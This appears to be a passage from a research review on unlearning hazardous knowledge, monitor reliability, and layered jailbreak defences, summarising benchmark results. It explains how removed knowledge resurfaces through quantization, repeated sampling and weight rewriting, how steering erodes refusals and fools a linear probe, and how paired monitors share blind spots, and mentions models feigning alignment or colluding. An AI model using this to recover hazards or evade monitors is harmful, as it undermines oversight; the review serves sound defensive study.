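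This is good evidence that developers can influence how easy a model is to monitor. However, success on three deliberately altered models does not show that the method would preserve monitoring in a model like GPT-6 Astra. The reward acts on what a model writes, and GPT-6 Astra may be able to do much of the work without writing anything. An operator who adopts a new model therefore has to measure the monitor's accuracy again on it, even if the monitor has not changed.

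## Removal, retained ability and relearning in unlearned models

Probes and monitors work only while someone runs them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them. Developers who publish weights therefore have a particular interest in unlearning, which changes the model itself. The edited model has to lack the chosen knowledge, keep its other abilities, and stay that way if someone trains it further. Several research groups have measured at least two of these properties on the same edited models.

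### Three unlearning objectives

Unlearning methods differ mainly in their objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Write p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text y after a prompt x, and E_F for an average over the forget set. Gradient ascent minimizes

L = E_F[log p(y | x; θ)]

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point because it lowers the log-probability of the text, and a logarithm has no lower limit. It also pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already almost stopped producing. The model computes each token's probability p from a raw score, and the slope of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p. This slope is only 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90%, but it is close to 1 for a token with a probability near zero.

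For negative preference optimization (NPO), let r be the edited model's probability for a forget text divided by the original model's. Training minimizes

L = (2/β) E_F[log(1 + r^β)]

where β is a constant. Differentiating this shows that each update equals gradient ascent's update multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1 and the two methods behave identically. With β at 0.1, a common choice, w falls to 0.18 once r reaches 10⁻¹⁰. A passage of 100 tokens reaches that ratio when each token's probability drops by about a fifth.

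Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. The developer picks a random direction u and a constant c, then minimizes

L = E_F‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_R‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) stands for the edited model's activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) for the original model's, and E_R for an average over the retain set. The forget term moves the activations for forbidden text towards a meaningless point, while the retain term, with weight α, keeps the activations for other text close to the original model's.

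### How strength trades removal against ability

In an invented worst case for RMU, forget text and retain text produce the same single activation, h. Its original value is 0 and the meaningless target is 10. Training minimizes (h − 10)² + αh², which gives h = 10/(1 + α). With α = 1 the activation moves to 5, and with α = 9 it moves only to 1. Whatever the value of α, training disturbs the retain text as much as the forget text. Real subjects fall somewhere between this case and one where the two kinds of text use entirely separate activations, so that both terms could reach zero and α would hardly matter.

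Ronchetti (2026) measured this trade-off in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, using a method designed to avoid it. The method records activations on harmless questions from the same field as the dangerous ones, finds the directions that account for most of that activity, and edits the weights only in the remaining directions. A threshold sets how much of the harmless activity to protect. The table gives results for one version of the method on IBM's Granite-4.2-3B. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help with attacks, and the general ones from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Both tests are multiple-choice, and the last two columns subtract the 25% expected from guessing.

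| Harmless activity protected | Hazardous questions correct | General questions correct | Hazardous knowledge removed | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.4% | 52.4% | – | – |
| 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 18% | 16% |
| 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% | 52% | 41% |
| 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 72% | 64% |

At every setting, the edit destroyed nearly as much general knowledge as hazardous knowledge.

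### An early joint test

MUSE, the 2024 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, was an early attempt to test unlearned models on many properties together. Its design shows why one score is not enough to evaluate unlearning. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because it used 7-billion-parameter models and methods that others have since refined.

The researchers tested eight methods. Six were versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each run alone, then combined with either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on retain text. The seventh, task vectors, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The eighth, Who's Harry Potter, adjusts the output probabilities away from those of such a copy.

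In the news test, the forget set contained BBC articles published after the base model's release. Lee and colleagues also trained a reference model that never saw these articles. Three of the measures below are text-overlap scores out of 100. Privacy leakage measures how easily an outsider can tell that the articles were in the training data. Its target is 0, with a tolerance of 5 either way.

| Model or method | Forgotten text reproduced | Forgotten facts recalled | Privacy leakage | Retained facts recalled |
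|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
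| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The reference model scored 33.1 on questions about articles it had never read, because a model can partly answer such questions from general knowledge. A score of zero after unlearning therefore shows that the model has lost more than the articles taught it.

Gradient ascent came closest to the privacy target, just outside the tolerance, but its model could no longer answer anything. Lee and colleagues checked the model after each pass through the data and stopped once its score on retained facts fell below the reference model's 55.0, so the score dropped from at least 55 to zero within a single pass. The drift penalty prevented this collapse and preserved about four-fifths of the score on retained facts, but more than half of the excess recall of facts meant to be forgotten remained.

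The two remaining properties concern larger and repeated removal requests. Gradient ascent, NPO and their variants retained less ability when the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and similarly after four successive removal requests. No method satisfied all six properties.

### Zero recall with nothing left

In *GROM*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (August 2026) ran MUSE with newer methods and again found models that passed the forgetting tests but lost the knowledge they were supposed to keep. On both the news articles and the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent scored zero for reproducing the text, recalling its facts and retaining other facts. GradDiff, which adds training on the retain set, also had perfect forget scores on the books, but kept only 0.13 of the original 67.01 points for retained facts. In the paper's averaged score for the news test, gradient ascent's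 useless model still scores higher than the unedited one, 46.64 to 40.50.

The same thing happened with dangerous knowledge. GradDiff cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 73% to 27%, but it also cut accuracy on MMLU from 65% to 26%, so the model was close to guessing on both tests.

A model can lose all measured recall of the forget text and still keep other knowledge. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, also scored zero on both forget measures for the books, but it scored 48.27 on retained knowledge. GROM, the method that Batorski and colleagues introduced, scored 65.56. It calculates an edit directly from a formula instead of training the model repeatedly. The formula balances three aims: leaving outputs on retain text unchanged, shifting outputs on forget text by a chosen amount, and keeping the edit small.

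On the books, GROM reduced reproduction of the text from 99.56 to 2.40 and did little damage to the model, but the model still recalled more of the books' facts than a reference model never trained on them (36.89 against 28.90). On the news articles, it recalled fewer of the facts it was meant to forget than the reference model did, but its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 54.31 to 26.37. GROM did not combine thorough removal with little damage in either test.

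The researchers then stored the edited models' weights with 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. SimNPO's score for reproducing the books rose from 0 to 72.5, while GROM's rose only from 2.40 to 2.9. SimNPO had apparently suppressed the text with weight changes so small that rounding erased them.

### Six methods against three recovery methods

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) makes recovery part of the benchmark. Qian, Zhang and colleagues observe that an edited model may fail to state a fact when asked directly but still use it in reasoning. For example, it might be unable to give Tom Cruise's nationality but correctly name the continent his country is on.

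They therefore wrote indirect questions of six logical types. These require chaining two facts, applying a general rule to a case, recognising a person by another name, eliminating alternatives, finding a shared property, or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. One dataset has 500 questions of each type about facts from Wikidata, and the other covers the Harry Potter books.

The six unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors and two more recent ones, prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) and attention shifting (AS). PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely next tokens at the points where a sensitive answer begins. AS weakens the model's attention to important words in the text to be forgotten. The researchers applied all six methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, choosing settings for each combination of method and model.

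They measured forgetting as the relative fall in accuracy:

forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

The researchers tried to recover forgotten answers by sampling repeatedly, altering the prompts and storing the model in 4-bit form, none of which supplies the missing facts. The recovery rate for each method is the share of successfully forgotten questions that the model answers again. Robustness is 100% minus the highest recovery rate. Utility is the unlearned model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as a percentage of the original model's score.

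Forgetting varied greatly with the type of question. On Llama, task vectors achieved a forgetting score of 63.5% on chained questions but 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards. After attention shifting, Llama got better at questions that apply a rule, so its forgetting score there was −54.8%. A benchmark with only direct or chained questions would have missed these failures.

Much of the forgotten knowledge came back. With 4-bit storage, Llama models edited by gradient ascent recovered the answers to 85.7% of the direct questions and 88.5% of the indirect ones. Results also depended on the recovery method. On Qwen3 32B, attention shifting had a recovery rate of 0% with altered prompts and at most 4% with 4-bit storage, but 90.8% with repeated sampling. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since one correct answer in five attempts counted as a recovery. Still, the edit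 would have looked almost perfectly robust if only the other two tests had been run.

None of the six methods combined strong forgetting, robustness and utility on any of the three models or either dataset. Qian and colleagues call this an "impossible triangle", but their evidence doesn't show that the combination is impossible. They plotted one setting for each pairing of method and model, and a different unlearning strength might have given a better balance. Still, a developer choosing among these methods as tested would not get all three properties together.

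### A forgetting score that does not add up

On Llama with the Wikidata facts, Qian and colleagues report that PALU achieved 93.0% forgetting and 87.1% robustness but cut the reasoning score to 49.9% of the original. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little, and recovery rates for what it did remove reached 76.3%.

The 93.0% is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown by question type. For PALU on Llama, the breakdown shows 21.0% forgetting on direct questions and between −26.0% and 80.6% on the six indirect types. All of these numbers are below 93.0%, so they can't average to it. The breakdown isn't labeled with a dataset, so it may describe the Harry Potter questions, but the paper does not explain the difference. The robustness figure is easier to trace, since PALU's highest recovery rate on Llama was 12.9%, and 100 − 12.9 is 87.1.

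If the breakdown is right, the contrast largely disappears. RMU's forgetting was 22.0% on direct questions, slightly higher than PALU's, and averaged about 50% on the indirect types, compared with PALU's 39%. PALU would then have halved the model's reasoning score without removing more knowledge than RMU. Its robustness would also mean less, because recovery rates count only questions that the model had stopped answering, and a model that still answers four-fifths of the direct questions it used to get right has little for an attacker to recover.

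PALU's robustness did not carry over to Qwen3 14B. It achieved 80.4% forgetting on direct questions there, but recovery rates reached 61.6%, which leaves a robustness of 38.4%. The loss of reasoning ability on Llama is good evidence against that configuration, but the claim of strong forgetting needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

### What counts as removed

Even without such discrepancies, two sound measurements can support different conclusions about whether knowledge is gone. When Ronchetti applied a second version of the method to Qwen3.5-4B, the share of harmful open-ended requests that the model complied with fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, but its accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 49.32% to 48.01%. Ronchetti acknowledges that the model could still recognize nearly as many correct answers and concludes that the edit mainly steers it towards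 refusal.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. Behavioural suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge under ordinary prompting. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge inside the model. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The survey found no method that achieves true forgetting.

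Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Shankar and colleagues consider it enough to keep a model from reciting a copyrighted book, because the harm comes from the output. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, because an attacker may have the weights and be willing to work at recovering the knowledge. Ronchetti's edit to Qwen could therefore be enough for a chatbot behind a company's own interface but not for a model that anyone can download.

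Internal representations can reveal a failure that doesn't show in a model's outputs. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, removed one class of images from image classifiers and compared the results with classifiers retrained without that class. One method, SCRUB, produced a classifier that got 0% of the forgotten images right and 98.98% of the others, which looks ideal. The researchers then measured how similarly two models arrange their activations for the same images, where 1 means they arrange them in the same way. On the forgotten images, an independently retrained classifier had an average similarity of 0.800 to the other retrained ones. SCRUB's classifier had a similarity of 0.517 to the retrained classifiers, lower than the original classifier's 0.580 before unlearning.

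Yong and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can give identical outputs while their representations differ, so testing outputs alone cannot establish that an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one. However, low similarity between representations does not prove that the old knowledge survives. Another method had a similarity score of only 0.087, which could equally reflect damage. Yong and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained unlearned classifiers further: the mismatch can let a classifier recover the forgotten class faster. These results are for image classifiers, and language models may behave differently.

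### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Relearning tests measure how easily further training restores removed knowledge. Their results mean little if the edit removed hardly any knowledge. Ronchetti reports that the edited Qwen model showed no recovery over 100 steps of training on hazardous text, while a model edited without the protective constraint regained half its loss in 30 steps. But in this test the edit had lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points, or 24 of 1,987 questions. Recovering half of that would have meant 12 more correct answers, a difference small enough that it could easily be noise.

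A model cannot retain dangerous material that was filtered out of its pretraining data, so filtering had seemed a more durable approach. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model lacking this information will not necessarily be slow to learn it later. Different weights can implement the same function, and the choice of weights affects how fast that function changes under training.

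Measuring the information in a released model can never, by itself, guarantee a minimum relearning time. Consider a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, so that a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same outputs as a = 6 and b = 1. A small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 13 for the first version and 37 for the second. The two versions contain the same information, but the second learns almost three times as fast. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose output carries no information about a task, yet which learns the task in a single step.

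They tested the idea on two existing models with 6.9 billion parameters, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They rewrote the weights without changing what either model computes, then gave every version the same amount of further training on hazardous biology questions. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
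|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed its apparent resistance on the training questions, while rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it appear resistant even though it had been trained on all the dangerous material. That new resistance would offer no protection, since an attacker could rewrite the weights again.

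The results on new questions are less one-sided, and they are a better guide to regained ability because a model can get training questions right by memorizing them. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With three runs each, that gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so it may reflect a lasting benefit but doesn't confirm one. At one point, Rosati and colleagues suggest that such filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. The data better support their more careful discussion, which limits the result to guarantees and leaves open whether filtering is useful.

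### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A month later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported in *DETER* that a developer can add resistance on top of filtering. They pretrained models from scratch, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training data with the most medical content, then used part of the removed text for one gradient ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

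Resistance is measured by how many tokens of medical text a model needed in further training before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows each count divided by the count for a same-size model with filtering alone. Token filtering is a finer version of filtering that hides individual medical words and phrases. General loss is the average error in predicting non-medical text, and the last column gives DETER's change relative to an unfiltered model.

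| Parameters | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | Change in general loss with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 | +0.02 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 | +0.04 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 | +0.01 |

At each model size, the results for removal, retained ability and resistance to relearning all come from the same pretrained model, so they provide evidence about the three properties together, which most unlearning papers lack. The advantage over filtering also grew with model size, even though the researchers used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model.

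The amount of knowledge a method initially removed was a poor predictor of how well the removal withstood further training. At 521 million parameters, RMU raised the error on medical questions slightly more than DETER did, but further training reversed the increase almost ten times as fast. The mismatch was more dramatic in an early design in which ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's running statistics, which determine the size of each update. Medical knowledge seemed to vanish, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of further training. The sharing also did enormous damage to predictions of biology text.

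Gradient ascent, which left models with no useful ability in MUSE, gave the best trade-off of the seven suppression objectives that Glarou and Jaggi tried. Ordinary training between the suppression steps may repair the damage to other abilities as it occurs. Stronger suppression at first made the model much more resistant to relearning with little loss of general ability, but beyond a certain point it mainly harmed the rest of the model.

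The protection remains small in absolute terms. In the largest model, 2.09 million tokens of medical text were enough to undo it. That is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, or 0.010% of the pretraining data. The share was about 0.017% for the smallest model, so undoing the suppression did not become harder relative to the amount of pretraining data. Damage to knowledge close to the target is also greater than the general loss suggests. Error on biology questions rose by 0.59 in the largest model, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for RMU.

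The experiments cover one subject and models of up to about a billion parameters, with one pretraining run per configuration. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the most effective of the learning rates and schedules they tried, but don't report results for rewritten weights like those in Rosati and colleagues' study. The twentyfold advantage might shrink against an attacker who could rewrite the weights.

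### What resistance costs

The methods that withstand some form of recovery differ widely in how long they take to run. On the Harry Potter test, Batorski and colleagues applied GROM in 0.3 minutes on one graphics chip, compared with 26.7 minutes for gradient ascent, 53.8 for SimNPO and 62.5 for NPO. GROM was also more robust than SimNPO to 4-bit storage, which rounds the model's weights. But surviving rounding is a much weaker requirement than surviving further training on the forgotten subject, so GROM's robustness and DETER's cannot be ranked on one scale.

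DETER adds one suppression step to every 50 ordinary ones, or about 2% more training computation if the batches are the same size. Glarou and Jaggi leave a full comparison of computing requirements to later work. An extra 2% would be modest for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. A developer who already has a finished model would have to repeat the whole of pretraining to use DETER, whereas RMU and GROM can edit the existing model.

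## Whether combining techniques supplies the missing property

Operators can usually combine safeguards, so a single technique may not need every property. For example, a monitor that uses little compute could run beside an accurate one, on a model whose developer has already removed some dangerous knowledge. This is a reasonable plan, but testing each technique separately doesn't show that the combined system has every required property at once.

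The invented operator needed to catch 90% of familiar harmful conversations and 80% of unfamiliar ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. Neither the small probe (82% and 81%) nor the large one (94% and 63%) met both targets. Running both probes and acting on a flag from either would catch at least 94% of familiar cases and 81% of unfamiliar ones, with an overhead of about 0.011%, far below the 1% limit. But each probe flags 1% of harmless conversations, so together they may flag up to 2%. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise the thresholds, and the probes then catch less. Whether the pair qualifies depends on how much their false alarms overlap, which can't be determined from separate tests of the two probes.

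### How far two monitors' errors overlap

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones, and the operator acts if either raises a flag. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful cases get past both. If they make identical errors, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds expense without catching any more harmful cases.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that applies to any two yes-or-no checks:

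both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table's figures for both misses and false alarms come from the formula.

| Correlation between errors | Harmful cases both miss | Harmless cases at least one flags |
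|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 0.28 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

When a flag from either monitor is enough to trigger action, an operator would like the misses to be unrelated and the false alarms to be identical. Acting only when both monitors raise a flag reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 0.01%, but the system would miss 19% of harmful cases.

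The correlation of 0.28 comes from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and trained probes on the models' activations to judge the same claims. An error meant accepting a false claim. Across 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, 9.1% of false claims were accepted by both of two probes of one simple kind. When the models answered yes or no themselves, with their answers adjusted to say "yes" as often as the probes, 13.3% were accepted by both models. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors, at 0.28 against 0.25.

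Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. It lowered the correlation between these probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns far more by measuring the actual pair than by checking who made the models.

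Larger panels soon stop helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of k language models is worth when their errors have an average correlation of 0.391:

effective votes = k / [1 + 0.391(k − 1)]

Nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. On two of the three datasets tested, the best single judge beat the whole panel, and on the third the panel won by 0.2 percentage points. In a review of evidence on AI-written software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly reports that mixing models made failures less correlated, but that reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. It recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update.

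These experiments used ordinary questions and tasks. Someone attacking a pair of monitors will look for inputs that get past both, so a correlation measured without an attacker probably makes the pair look safer than it is.

### Failures that alignment techniques share

The same problem affects broader plans for AI safety. Many developers favour defence in depth, stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each have a 10% probability of failure. All ten fail together in one in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

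To judge which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), another AI system (RLAIF) or a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters activations linked to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. The table lists the techniques that Dung and Mai mark as vulnerable to each of seven conditions.

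| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to feign good intentions | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
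| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Any two of the three feedback methods share at least five of the seven conditions, so combining them adds little protection against those conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only the last of the seven, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on using them together. But they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, so this combination is untested.

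Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it is not entirely consistent. In their table, iterated amplification is not at risk from deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how likely each failure condition is. Even so, a shared failure condition limits what stacking techniques can achieve. If there is a 5% chance that models learn to feign good intentions, and this would defeat every layer, the stack has at least a 5% chance of failing however many layers it has.

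### Changes that undo each other

Adding a safety technique helps less if it fails in the same cases as the techniques already in use. It can also damage a technique that was working, especially if both change the same model.

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this. It tested 417 combinations of unlearning, compression and knowledge editing, which changes particular facts that a model states. The order of the steps could greatly affect the results. With GradDiff unlearning, edits made by ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.99 out of 1 in one order and 0.32 in the other. With RMU, another unlearning method, the order changed the score by only 0.01. But when RMU was combined with one method of storing weights in 4 bits, the order changed accuracy on hazardous questions by 18 percentage points. With another 4-bit method, the difference was one point.

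General tests can miss interference between techniques. For one pair of editing and compression methods, reversing the order in which they were applied changed the edits' success by 0.24 but had almost no effect on the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

A change made for reasons unrelated to safety may also weaken it. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues steered models' activations to make them more useful, as a developer might. One version discouraged needless refusals, and the other encouraged answers in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers derived both from harmless examples. On Llama 3 8B, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but it raised the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. On Llama 2 7B, the second raised valid JSON output from 61% to 74% and harmful answers from 0%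 to 11.5%.

Xiong and colleagues trace much of the damage to the first few tokens of a reply, where these models usually begin a refusal. Steering makes a helpful or structured opening more likely, and the model then tends to continue in the same way. Steering also makes the activations for harmful requests more similar to those for harmless ones, which could affect a probe. If steering adds αv, a multiple of the direction v, to the activations h, a linear probe's weighted sum w · h changes by α(w · v) for every prompt. The toy probe with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 gave a prompt a score of 0.62. If steering lowers the first activation by 0.5, the weighted sum falls by 1 and the score falls to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.6, so the probe no longer flags the prompt.

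The models in this study are small and old, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by including harmful prompts in the data used to derive the steering. They advise developers to red-team the steered model, and to repeat the test whenever they change the steering direction, layer or strength.

Unlearning can have side effects too. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to remove refusals instead of knowledge, as a developer might for a specialist product that has to answer questions most chatbots decline. They targeted one subject at a time and measured refusals in seven. These are the results for Mistral 7B when the target was a category of general safety prompts:

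| Share of prompts refused | Before | After unlearning | After unlearning with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 37% | 41% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |

The MMLU score fell only from 59.1% to 58%, partly because the researchers selected versions of the model whose scores on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. A developer who used the same rule and checked refusals only on the target subject would have missed the loss of refusals elsewhere. Using retain data from the other subjects restored refusals on cybersecurity but only some of those on bias. Targeting cybersecurity reduced refusals on other subjects less. Refusals on cybersecurity fell from 67% to 6% and those on bias by only two points, though safety refusals dropped from 94% to 64%.

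### Predicting conflicts before testing

Testing every combination is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which ones are likely to conflict. A simple rule is that two defences are compatible if one acts before training and the other during it, or otherwise at different stages. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a rule based on what each defence does:

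1. If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it may overwrite the earlier one.
2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the earlier one depends on a weakness that the later one removes.

Some developers prove ownership of an image classifier by training it to give a secret response to a hidden pattern. Training the classifier to ignore such patterns also erases the proof of ownership.

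Duddu and colleagues checked both rules against experiments. On eight known combinations, their rule had a balanced accuracy of 90% and the simple rule 40%. They had refined their rule using earlier research, so the 30 combinations that nobody had tried before are a better test. On those, their rule scored 86% and the simple rule 36%.

That is accurate enough to decide what to test first. But the experiments used small image classifiers and didn't count lost accuracy on ordinary images as a conflict. The method also checks three or more defences in pairs, so it could miss a conflict that appears only when all of them are present.

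It may help to distinguish chatbot defences that make the model more cautious from those that make it more discerning. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 28 defences and combinations on older models that read both text and images. Safety reminders and extra safety training mostly made the models refuse more requests of every kind. Rewording the request or describing the image in text tended to make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining two defences that increased caution improved safety but also led to more refusals of harmless requests, while combining one of each kind gave a better balance between safety and answering harmless requests.

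### Combined defences against jailbreaks

The best evidence for layering defences comes from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tested them in combination. Luo and Han started with 19 jailbreak methods and 15 defences. The defences act at three stages: input guards screen the prompt, input modifications reword it or add instructions, and output guards screen the reply. Luo and Han picked five representative jailbreak methods and discarded the defences that most harmed ordinary answers. They then tested the remaining defences within each stage and combined the preferred ones across stages.

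The table shows how much some combinations reduced the success rate of the five methods on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Answer quality is a separate measure, based on how often a judge model preferred the protected model's ordinary answers to a reference model's.

| Defences | Reduction in jailbreak success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Two output guards | 83.7% | −7.4% |
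| Four output guards | 87.6% | −9.1% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% |

With the two input guards, jailbreaks succeed at 17.7% of their original rate, and with the two output guards, at 16.3%. If the two pairs failed independently, using all four guards would leave 0.177 × 0.163, or about 2.9%. The measured figure was 5.4%, which is nearly twice as high but still far lower than with either pair alone. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over several jailbreak methods and two models. The losses in answer quality overlapped much more, at 7.0% and 7.4% separately and 7.8% together. This is close to what an operator wants, since each pair stopped most of the jailbreaks the other missed and added little further loss in quality.

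Stacking four guards at the same stage worked less well. If the four output guards had failed independently, they would have left about 2.7% of the original success rate, based on their separate results, but they left 12.4%. Spreading four guards over two stages gave better protection with a smaller loss of quality, though part of the difference may come from which guards were used.

Order mattered here as well. Two input modifications, a safety reminder and a demonstration of a refusal, reduced jailbreak success by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other. The more effective order also reduced answer quality more, by 13.9% instead of 9.7%.

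Luo and Han then tested three recommended combinations on newer models, using 200 harmful goals, most of them new. They also counted how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts each system blocked. Each cell lists the GPT-5.4-mini result first and the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite result second.

| Combination | Reduction in jailbreak success | Change in answer quality | Harmless prompts blocked |
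|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 100% / 96.3% | +1.4% / −0.5% | 7.6% / 8.0% |
| Two input guards, two output guards | 92.3% / 96.1% | −1.9% / −2.5% | 8.0% / 7.2% |
| Two small input guards | 90.4% / 84.8% | −6.3% / −10.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% |

Each row gives results for three properties of the same assembled system. Together, the results show that layers can protect strongly against known jailbreaks with little loss of answer quality. An operator who also wanted to block at most 2% of these harmless prompts would have to accept the weaker protection of the two small guards. The prompts are deliberately borderline, so block rates on ordinary traffic should be lower.

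The largest combination also needs more computing than the two small guards. Its guard models have 43 billion parameters in total and added 2.16 seconds to the average reply of Llama 3 8B. The two small guards have 7 billion parameters and added no measurable delay.

Luo and Han acknowledge that they optimized the defences one stage at a time. Defences at different stages may interact, and two that do poorly alone might work well together, so they may have discarded a better combination. This doesn't affect the figures for the combinations they tested. A more serious limit for an operator is that Luo and Han chose jailbreak methods by their success against unprotected models and left out attacks that develop over several messages. The results don't show how well the layers would stop an attacker who studies them and adapts.

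### When a further layer helps

Adding another monitor can supply missing detection. If the operator acts on any flag, the combined system catches at least as much as its best monitor, as long as no monitor changes what another one reads. How much more it catches depends on how often the monitors miss the same cases, so the operator has to run every monitor on the same harmful cases and count those that all of them miss.

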